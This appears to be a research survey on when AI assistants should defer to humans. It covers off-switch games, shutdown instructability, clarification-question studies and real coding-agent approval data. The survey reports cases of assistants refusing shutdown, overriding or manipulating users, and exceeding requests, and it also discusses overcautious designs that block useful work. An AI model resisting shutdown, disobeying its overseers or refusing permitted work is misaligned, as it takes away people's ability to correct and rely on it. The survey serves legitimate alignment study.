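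Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes objections from Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky's replies. Russell mainly objects to the fifth premise, arguing that the assistant could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He adds that even if they had left out the true utility function, the assistant might still find one close enough to give people 99.9% of the value they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve alone. Yudkowsky replies that the assistant doesn't have to become certain, only to reach the point where more evidence isn't worth collecting. He expects its average estimate to be disastrously wrong by then.

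Russell also argues that staying on to observe people is itself an action. If staying on might do harm, the assistant has reason to propose it and let the human decide, as in the off-switch game. This works if she knows the value of everything the assistant would go on to do. The "wait" reply in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* needed the same strong assumption.

The main question, according to Astral Codex Ten, is whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Milli and colleagues' simulations partly support Yudkowsky, since missing features were enough to make a robot's independence harmful. But the simulations used a small artificial game, and they can't show how far from human values a much more capable system would end up.

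Fully updated deference is a problem because an assistant with a wrong model can conclude, by the same calculation as one with a correct model, that disobeying the human benefits her. In Carey's example, the faulty robot expects its refusal to shut down to be good for the human. Neth raised the same problem about an assistant's initial beliefs. If the model is correct, disobedience does benefit the human, and she loses only a veto she would have used by mistake. But human oversight is supposed to find out whether the model is correct, so it can't depend on the assistant's confidence that it is. Carey describes a shutdown button as a safeguard for when all other assurances have failed.

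In the running example, suppose the assistant has finished learning, and let w be the probability that its model is wrong, meaning that it mistakes good actions for bad ones and bad ones for good. The expected payoff is 8 − 12w if the assistant acts on its own judgement and 8 − 12ε if it obeys a human with error rate ε. Obedience is therefore better whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than the human is on a given day. Her mistakes also tend to be scattered over different days, while a wrong model makes the same mistake every day.

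Researchers are unlikely to bring w down to zero. In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one reader argued that an assistant can cope with an irrational human if it knows exactly how she is irrational, and that the real problem is a wrong model of her. Freedman agreed that the problem was severe and thought researchers could not eliminate such errors without fully simulating human minds. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until then.

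### When the assistant stops asking

An assistant can also be wrong about how available the human is. If it overestimates her availability, it sends requests, receives fewer answers than expected and lowers its estimate. If it underestimates her availability, it may stop sending requests and so never find out that she would have answered.

Suppose that in the running example the assistant stays idle when nobody answers, so it should defer only if her availability is above 0.5. She actually answers 80% of the time, but the assistant gives this rate a probability of only 25% and gives the other 75% to a rate of 30%. Its average estimate is 0.425, so it expects 3.4 from deferring and 4 from acting. If it considers only the current decision, it acts every time, so its estimate never changes. It gets 4 a day on average, when it could get 6.4 by deferring.

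The assistant expects a trial request to lose only 0.6. If the human answered, its estimate of the chance that she answers would rise to about 0.54, making deferring the better choice. The trial would make up for this loss within five more days, even if the assistant learned nothing further. An assistant that plans far enough ahead therefore has reason to make the request.

This problem occurred in simulations by Rosenthal and colleagues, where a robot started by assuming that nobody was ever available. Its best plan therefore included no questions, and a version that always followed its current best plan learned very slowly. When a version that also tried other actions had to learn how accurate people were, it learned faster about the person it visited more often.

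Underestimating the human's accuracy can be even harder to correct, because the assistant may treat her objections as further evidence that she is unreliable. Suppose an action is bad, but the assistant is 99% sure that it is good. The assistant thinks the human is equally likely to be careful, with a 5% error rate, or careless, with a 40% error rate. Her expected error rate is then 22.5%, far above the 2% that an assistant this confident can tolerate, so it acts without asking.

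If she objects anyway, the probability that she is careful falls from 50% to about 13%, while the assistant's confidence in the action falls only from 99% to about 97%. She would have to refuse the action five times in a row before the assistant stopped expecting to gain by taking it, and she may not get the chance to refuse if it never asks her.

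## How language-model agents decide whether to ask

An agent built on a language model, which can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, gets its habits of asking from training and from the product's instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for example, reports that the company trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Developers don't train these models by solving assistance games, and the agent doesn't calculate Δ. It could still behave as if it did, by asking more when it is unsure and less when questions are burdensome or answers are slow.

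Most experiments on how agents decide whether to ask use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person. Records of real use show how people respond to agents, but they seldom show whether a particular question was worth asking. As before, the calculations with the running example are not published results.

### Adding the calculation to a language model

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that does make the comparison. Their method, REVOIR, works with an existing language model and requires no further training. At each turn it goes through four steps:

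1. The language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The scores serve as probabilities.
2. It drafts some possible questions. For each question, it imagines how a user would answer under each hypothesis, updates the probabilities and estimates how good its response would then be.
3. It estimates how good its response would be if it acted now.
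4. It asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and writing an answer, is better than the result of acting now.

This is the value of information from Good's theorem minus a penalty for asking. Every estimate comes from a language model, so the comparison is only as accurate as the model's guesses about what people want and how they would reply.

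Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent prepares meals for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of users whose profiles it had seen as examples, and 56% for new users. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than REVOIR. Without any example profiles, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as always asking, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

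The comparison of question counts favours REVOIR somewhat, because the other methods did not consider the burden of asking. However, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the others could ask while cooking.

In REVOIR's model, the user answers every question. If she instead answers with probability a, the gain from asking is multiplied by a. In the running example, a question with a penalty of 1 is worth asking only if a is above 0.25, but REVOIR would ask it no matter how rarely she replied.

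Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a simulated user who sometimes gave dismissive replies such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR's accuracy held up even when most replies were like this, whereas ordinary prompting methods did worse. But these replies arrive at once and let the assistant move on, while an assistant that gets no reply has to decide how long to wait.

### Correction as a substitute for asking

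An assistant can also learn what a person wants by acting and letting her correct the result. Suppose that in the running example the human reviews the action afterwards and, if it was bad, undoes a share s of the harm. Acting first is then worth 4 + 4s, so with a query cost of c the incentive to defer is

Δ = 4(1 − s) − c

If asking a question lowers the payoff by 1, the assistant should ask only if a correction would undo less than three quarters of the harm. Corrections may also take less of the user's time than questions, since she makes them only when the action was bad, which is a fifth of the time. But she has to notice the mistake, and some actions are hard to undo.

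REVOIR allows for this by adding the expected value of a second attempt to the value of acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. The assistant's first answer was final in one set-up, while in the other a simulated user could reject it and explain what she had meant. The table shows averages per conversation for a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The word budget is how much the user is willing to read and write per message without penalty. ReAct is a common method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions.

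| Method | Questions if the answer is final | Questions if the user can correct it | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it, while the other two methods asked more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections combined. This is true for every word budget except the smallest, where the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2. REVOIR and ReAct were about equally accurate with this model, so REVOIR's main benefit was that it bothered the user less.

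Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, almost stopped asking questions under most methods when it expected corrections. The theory recommends asking less in that situation, but the model asked very few questions anyway, so it may have been following a habit.

Real people might also correct an assistant less readily than the simulated user did. Human annotators who read a sample of the conversations would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected.

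Giving an ordinary agent more time to reason didn't help it decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions, while its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. They saw similar trends in other models and concluded that the models spent the extra reasoning on composing an answer rather than on deciding whether to ask. More reasoning can make asking unnecessary if the model can work out the missing fact, but here the missing fact was what the user had in mind.

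An assistant can sometimes answer an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant, by covering every interpretation. When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the story. Its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. But an agent that has to delete one of two folders can't cover both interpretations.

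### Asking for help that can only lose points

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how models respond to losing points for seeking help. Its seven main models were small or medium-sized open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. Each faced 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could either answer or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned 0. The prompt stated how accurate the expert was (60%, 80% or 95%) and how many points the model would lose for consulting, split into a fixed deduction and a deduction for waiting.

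The expert's answer replaced the model's own, so in this experiment consulting is closer to deferring than to asking. If z is the probability that the model's own answer is right, it should consult only if

z < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting cost

You et al. estimated z for each question in advance from the probabilities the model gave the four options when no expert was available. They then varied the terms of consultation across 54 combinations.

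All seven models consulted more often when they were less confident, as a rational assistant would. But they barely responded to the expert's accuracy. When it rose from 60% to 95% and consulting had no cost, consultation should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Adding a waiting cost of 0.1 should have reduced consultation by 10 to 16 points, but in four models consultation rose by 12 to 14 points.

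At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5, less than it would get for a wrong answer of its own. The models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases. No amount of uncertainty about the question could justify this, so the result doesn't depend on the estimates of z.

Many models had this problem, but not all. In a wider comparison of 46 models, including some of OpenAI's GPT-6 series, You and colleagues could be confident that, at the highest waiting cost, 28 consulted more than 5% of the time and 16 did so more than half the time.

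On separate arithmetic tasks, all seven models almost always identified the larger of two numbers. But when they had to work out which option had the higher expected score from the stated accuracies and costs, they were right only 59% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they were right between 83% and almost 100% of the time. In the question-answering task, however, adding the scores to the prompt made the models' own answers less accurate.

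Delay had an even stranger effect in a second task, where eight models could consult a larger language model that was right 64% of the time. In one version, the prompt included a penalty of 0.01 points per second of waiting and gave the expected delay as a server status. Phi-4-mini-instruct's rate of consultation fell from 68.6% to 29.7% as the delay grew to 20 seconds, but rose back to 70.8% when the delay was 150 seconds. A longer delay could only reduce a rational assistant's rate of consultation, since consulting was worth an average of 0.44 points at 20 seconds and −0.86 at 150 seconds.

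You and colleagues then used a simple rule outside the model to choose between the same stored answers. It scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The rule did just as well with a single estimate of each model's overall accuracy as with the model's confidence on each question. Fine-tuning three of the models on the task also brought their choices much closer to the best ones, although those choices became less consistent between conditions in which consulting was worth the same. Designers may therefore get better results by keeping the decision outside the language model, as in the purchasing study of agents that share one manager.

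These experiments provide little evidence about how models treat people, because the expert was either a number in a prompt or another model. The models' reasoning mode was also off in the main tests, and You and colleagues included only models that consulted the expert between 5% and 95% of the time when help was free.

### Which questions agents ask simulated users

In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for simulated users with different habits and ways of speaking. On tasks that required looking something up, these users often left out part of what they wanted. Only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of such cases. Of the 609 questions all the models asked across all tasks, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% concerned one the user had already stated. The rest were unrelated to any requirement.

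The agents responded more clearly to explicit instructions. On tasks that required acting, they asked in 78% of cases when the user had said she wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when she had told them to act.

Some answers made the agent perform worse. In one case an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated people named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. All four attempts failed, while an attempt that used the original request without asking a question succeeded. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which guarantees a gain only on average.

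The simulated users made the mistake in that case, and real people might have known the right year or said they didn't mind. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), sixteen users of coding agents rated replies that a simulation of them had written. They marked about half as sounding like them, 10% to 15% as not like them, and the rest as in between. Figures from simulated users are therefore better for comparing agents than for predicting how often a real person will be helpful.

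Agents seem to respond less to stakes than the theory requires. In the off-switch game, an assistant that would otherwise act has more reason to defer when the action could do more harm. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, describes tests in which coding agents received 2,208 incomplete requests for work on servers and similar systems. Warnings about the consequences did not significantly reduce how often the agents went ahead when the target was unclear.

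A direct instruction had a much larger effect in another study that Playtech describes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, went beyond the user's request in 17.1% of tests without a sentence telling it to get the user's consent, and in none of the tests with that sentence.

### Questions and corrections in real use

In about 500,000 Claude Code sessions recorded by Anthropic, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is consistent with an agent that asks more when it is unsure, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. By Claude's own classification, 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to defer by getting approval or confirmation before acting.

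Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent data set of real coding sessions, shows the opposite. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two sources cover different groups of users and may count questions differently, so they don't show which is more common in general.

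Both rates are low compared with how often people object afterwards. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, roughly 15 times as often as the agent asked for clarification. Real users of coding agents therefore seem to rely heavily on correcting the agent afterwards. That may be efficient, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface were irreversible. But an average rate of asking doesn't show whether agents ask before those few actions, when a question would be most useful.

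People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The people who became experienced users may also have been different from the start, with harder tasks.

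### What people approve

When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) puts the approval rate at 93% and says that people stop paying close attention after many requests. The Japanese news site ITmedia gives a later figure of 97% in *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*. But when Claude Code presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time.

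Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. ITmedia also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks for Anthropic without knowing what it was measuring. At some point in each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests.

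These were real people, but they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, the drop over a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

Given the testers' figures, an agent has little or no incentive to defer. If a supervisor in the running example refuses 3% of good actions and stops 17% of bad ones, Δ is about 0.4, compared with 4 for a perfect human. If she stops only 5% of bad ones, Δ is slightly below zero even before any query cost, so an agent that reasoned like the assistant in the off-switch game would do better not to ask.

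An agent should not treat each approval as evidence of what its user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that learned from such approvals would become more confident with each one, and so have less reason to defer.

People seem more attentive to questions about what to do than to questions about how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. This division makes sense if each side decides what it knows most about, since the user knows what she wants and the agent may know better which file to change. It also suggests that asking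 for approval of a plan is more useful than asking for approval of one command among dozens.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, which doesn't stop for most approvals (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The approval rates above therefore come from a way of working that is becoming less common.

### How long real agents wait

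Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how many agents people run at once in Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other work. In one week in June, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time. Within OpenAI, nearly 29% of users had five or more working at once at some point. Most outside users therefore probably still rarely had several agents waiting for their attention, but this was probably not unusual within OpenAI.

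Anthropic's staff had a similar experience. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises an internal study that Anthropic published in October. In interactive sessions, the agent was idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." Fortin writes for a software company that sells AI products. The figure is also probably an upper limit on the time lost to unanswered questions, because an agent that has finished its task is idle too.

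A developer can shorten the wait by letting the agent continue without an answer. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes an update of 1 July 2026 that let the agent carry on if the user hadn't replied to a question within 60 seconds. A later fix changed this behaviour. The office workers who used the Fridays took five minutes on average to reply at their desks. If a user takes that long on average and is equally likely to reply at any moment, she will answer fewer than one question in five within the minute, and the agent will decide the rest by itself.

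## Designs that do not rest on the incentive alone

An assistant that defers only because it expects to gain will stop deferring when the human's answer isn't worth the wait. Designers can instead require an assistant to defer, or at least to hold back, regardless of what it expects to gain. This protects the human when Δ is negative, but every such design still needs something from her. As before, the calculations with the running example are not published results.

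### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define what it takes for a person to stay in control of an assistant, whatever the assistant's reasons for its behavior. In their shutdown problem, the assistant acts first. The human sees some of the results and either asks it to shut down or lets it continue, following any rule, rational or not. The assistant then decides how to respond. It counts as shut down only if any agents it has created have stopped too.

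An assistant is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human asks it to shut down, it always does.
- Vigilance: the assistant behaves in such a way that the human always asks for shutdown when she should. She should ask whenever, given what she has seen, letting the assistant continue has a lower expected value than shutting it down.
- Caution: shutting down has an expected value of at least 0. Without this condition, an assistant could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

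Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected payoff from such an assistant is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse for her than shutdown, she asks for shutdown and gets it. She therefore does at least as well as if the assistant always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that shutdown is worth at least 0. The proof doesn't depend on the assistant's beliefs, because an obedient assistant shuts down when asked even if it is 99% sure the human is making a mistake.

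Vigilance requires the most from the human, and if she lapses even once, the proof no longer applies. How much she loses depends on the task. Suppose an action is worth +20 with probability 0.2 and −10 with probability 0.8, and she can tell which it is. If she stops every bad action, her expected payoff is 4. If she misses half of them, it is 0, and if she misses more, it is negative. In the running example, her expected payoff would still be 4 if she missed every bad action.

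Vigilance also depends on what a person knows. In the running example, someone who is asleep has no information that would give her a reason to stop the action, so she counts as vigilant. The guarantee holds, since 4 is more than 0, but the bad action still runs whenever it comes up. A person who always asks for shutdown also counts as vigilant, though her assistant never does anything. Carey and Everitt point out that the more a person knows about what the assistant will do, the less often she has to stop it to remain vigilant.

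Carey and Everitt test whether a person is in control by asking what would happen if she wanted something else. They call an assistant *non-obstructive* over a range of possible preferences if, for each of them, she would do at least as well with the assistant as with it shut down, given how she would then behave. They prove that an assistant is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in her preferences and behaviour that leaves her vigilant. So if it sometimes disobeys or lets her vigilance lapse, there are preferences she could have had under which she would be better off with it shut down.

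An assistant needs less supervision if it is what Carey and Everitt call *shutdown aligned*, meaning that it shuts down whenever the human should want it to, whether or not she asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she says, but still shuts down when it should because it has worked out her preferences. If she cared only about being obeyed, this chatbot would leave her worse off than having no chatbot. Shutdown alignment suits an absent human best, but it relies entirely on the assistant's judgement of what she wants.

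Other designs try to remove the assistant's interest in whether she asks for shutdown. Under *utility indifference*, the assistant receives a compensating reward that leaves it equally well off whether or not she asks. It obeys a shutdown request, but until it receives one it plans as if none could come, so it may create other agents that won't shut down. *Causal indifference* fixes this by having the assistant prepare for both possibilities while ignoring its own influence on which one occurs. Neither method gives the assistant a reason to keep her well informed. To show that these assistants are shutdown instructable, Carey and Everitt have to assume that indifference is enough to make her vigilant.

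They also propose a direct method, letting the assistant pursue its task only in ways that satisfy all three conditions. But checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who knew that function could build an assistant to maximise it and would have little need for her instructions.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference part of what the assistant maximises. The assistant has five separate scores, and its total is

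α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

where the weights become smaller from α₁ to α₅. The scores are:

- U₁, deference: +1 if the assistant proposes an action and waits, −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off;
- U₂, access to the off switch: a penalty for changing the probability that the switch works;
- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise;
- U₄, caution: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved;
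- U₅, the task: the ordinary payoff, between −B and B.

The setting is the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, except that the assistant can also send messages. Nayebi's single-round theorem requires three gaps between the weights:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅
α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅
α₄ > 2B·α₅/c

where c is the smallest penalty above zero that the caution score can impose. If these hold, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids the caution penalty. Only within those limits does it maximise the task payoff.

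In the running example, B is 20. If c is 1, the weights 83, 60, 42, 41 and 1 are enough. An assistant that waits instead of acting gains 166 on deference. The most it could lose by waiting is 165 (84 on truthfulness, 41 on caution and 40 on the task), so it waits.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the human's reply, so the assistant waits even for someone who makes mistakes, knows less than it does or approves everything. In the File Deletion Game, always waiting without saying anything would lower the payoff, but Nayebi's assistant can truthfully tell the human which code it has.

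The human in this model always replies, either allowing the action or stopping it. If she never replied, the assistant would still have reason to wait, because its deference score rewards waiting whether or not an answer comes. In the running example, it would give up the 4 it could expect from acting. If a pipe were leaking, it would leave the valve open while the damage grew. It wouldn't switch itself off either, because that would lower its deference score, as acting without permission would.

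The assistant defers here whatever the human does, but a good outcome still depends on the human. Nayebi gives the example of an action worth −2 when doing nothing is worth −1. If the human approves everything, the assistant waits for permission and then takes the harmful action. To prove that the assistant's expected task payoff is at least 0, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, and then uses Carey and Everitt's result.

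The multi-step theorem covers T rounds and allows for errors in the assistant's scores and planning. Any agents it creates must inherit the same scores. The probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or incurs the caution penalty is at most

ε·C·(1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

where ε combines the two kinds of error, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. If there are no errors, the probability is zero.

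This bound is much less useful than the single-round theorem. The gaps between the weights must exceed anything the assistant could gain in later rounds, so later rounds must count for little. Nayebi puts the limit on γ at 1/3 or lower by treating the gaps one at a time, but widening one gap forces other weights up, so all the conditions can hold together only if γ is below 1/11. For larger values, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards. Even at γ = 0.08, the sum in brackets is about 8 billion after ten rounds, so the bound is uninformative unless the errors are almost zero. The theorem's lower bound on the human's benefit over many rounds is never above zero, partly because it allows for shutdown being worth as much as the best possible task outcome.

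In the 2025 version, Nayebi presents the design as implementable and suggests measures for current language models, such as using the probability of a stop token to score deference. In a 2026 workshop version, Nayebi cautions that the results are not a ready-made solution for these models and that methods for learning the scores are still needed.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Under Nayebi's ranking, the assistant needs approval for everything it does, even if the human has approved the same thing many times before. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that asks less as it gains experience. The agent asks when its situation is too different from those in which it has already seen what a mentor would do.

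In each of T rounds, the agent observes a situation x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, it does what the mentor would do. The payoff μ of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in that round. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus its own.

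The agent has to be able to apply her answers to similar situations. If π(x) is what the mentor does in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·(distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. In other words, an action that the mentor would choose in one situation must be nearly as safe as her own choice in a similar one. A later paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot, provided that they are similar in other ways.

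Even this isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The proof divides the possible situations into so many independent regions that the agent never asks about most of them. It has to guess in each of those regions, and the small risks add up.

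The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent then uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do and asks some questions at random to improve its predictions. It also asks whenever it has no record of her choosing the predicted action in a similar situation. It still makes some wrong predictions, but it acts on them only in familiar situations, where they do little harm. Its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero as T grows.

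The agent may need a very long time to become self-sufficient. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With n = 1, the agent needs 64 times as many rounds to halve the bound on its share of questions. With n = 10, it needs over 4 trillion times as many. These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask fewer questions.

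*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improves this bound. With n = 10, halving the new bound takes about 4 million times as many rounds. The paper also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in a world where some actions can never be undone. An agent that faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, can't learn safely by trial and error. With a mentor, its average shortfall per round and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero. The shortfall is measured against a mentor who starts from the same place and makes her own choices throughout, so an agent that ruins its prospects early can't count as successful just because it makes the best of what remains.

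Earlier research, including a 2020 paper by Cohen and Hutter, combined asking for help with Bayesian inference about what kind of world the agent is in. Plaut and colleagues object that the agent's initial beliefs must then include the true world, or something close to it, and that the calculations are usually impractical. They add that most of this research covers only safety, and that any reward guarantees are based on how well the agent does from its current position, even if its own mistakes put it there. They also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy that requires less of the mentor. If she takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one, the agent can eventually do as well as possible, but the result covers only a finite number of situations and possible worlds.

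In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor always answers before the agent has to act. If she is absent, the agent can't get the help that the proofs rely on, and nothing limits the harm if it acts alone in an unfamiliar situation. She must also be competent, because the agent learns to be only about as safe as she is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if there is no such person. The model gives her a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover a mentor who becomes less careful over the course of a day. With such a mentor, a single careless answer could mislead the agent in every similar situation.

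This agent never estimates how reliable the mentor is, so underestimating her can't be what makes it stop asking. Its weak point is its measure of similarity. If that measure misses an important difference between two situations, the agent will act without asking.

### A night with nobody awake

Suppose an assistant is moving a company's records to a new system overnight. It can undo the copying and checking, but not the last step of deleting the old records. As in the running example, the deletion is worth +10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong. The manager is asleep but will make the correct decision in the morning. Delaying only the deletion until then reduces the payoff by 1, while delaying all the work reduces it by 3.

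The assistant is 99% sure that the copies are sound. By its own estimate, deleting at once is worth 9.7 and leaving the deletion to the manager is worth 8.9, so the incentive alone would lead it to delete. The table compares the expected payoffs if this confidence is justified with those if the copies are sound only 80% of the time.

| What the assistant does | Payoff if 99% is right | Payoff if 80% is right | Expected irreversible harm at 80% |
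|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes at once | 9.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Stops all work until morning | 6.9 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Finishes the reversible work, then waits | 8.9 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Asks a second overseer | 9.8 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Deletes a tenth of the records, then waits | 9.0 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

The second overseer answers at once and is wrong one time in ten, and anything she refuses waits for the manager. This arrangement gives the highest payoff in both columns, but only because her mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. If she relied on the same faulty check of the copies and so approved every bad deletion, the payoff in the 80% case would fall to 3.9, slightly less than with no overseer. Shared errors like this are a particular concern if the second overseer is another AI system with similar training.

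Deleting only a tenth of the records reduces the possible harm from 20 to 2, though harm is just as likely. This assumes that harm is proportional to the number of records deleted, which would be wrong if losing a few made the rest unusable.

The formal designs lead to different choices here. A shutdown-instructable assistant could delete the records, because the sleeping manager hasn't asked it to stop. If she wants to make that decision herself, she has to say so before she goes home. The caution condition helps differently, by requiring that she can stop the assistant without coming to harm, for example from a half-finished move.

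Nayebi's assistant would stop all work until morning, because it needs approval even to copy a file. The manager could approve all the reversible work in advance as a single action, though this raises Freedman's problem of deciding what counts as one action.

A mentor-query agent would delete the records if the manager had chosen to do so in a similar enough case. Otherwise it would ask her and get no answer, and the theorems don't cover what it should do next. Its designers would have to add a default, such as staying idle.

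### What the rules waste

If an assistant's estimates are right, any rule that changes its decision lowers the expected payoff. In the overnight case, suppose the designer forbids deletion without the manager's approval. If the assistant's 99% confidence is justified, the rule lowers the payoff by an average of 0.8 a night and delays a safe deletion on 99 nights out of 100.

The case for the rule is that the designer knows its main drawback in advance. The delay loses 1 a night, whatever the assistant believes. The harm from leaving out the rule depends on how often the assistant is wrong when it is confident and on whether it has judged the manager correctly, and the designer may learn both only after the records are gone. Waiting is better if the assistant is right less than 95% of the time when it claims 99% confidence. At 80%, the rule gains 3 a night.

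This argument seems convincing for the deletion, where the harm from waiting is small and predictable. It is much weaker in an emergency, when doing nothing may cause irreversible harm. A rule for a leaking pipe would have to let the assistant close the valve before anyone answered.

Somebody also has to decide which steps are irreversible. If the assistant decides, its mistakes can weaken the rule just as they weakened the incentive. A rule that covers too much would send people so many requests that they would stop reading them. But Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, and if that share is typical, a rule limited to those actions would seldom interrupt anyone.

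The rule also depends on what the manager does in the morning. If she approves every deletion without looking at the copies, the payoff in the 80% case is 3, compared with 4 if the assistant had deleted the records overnight.
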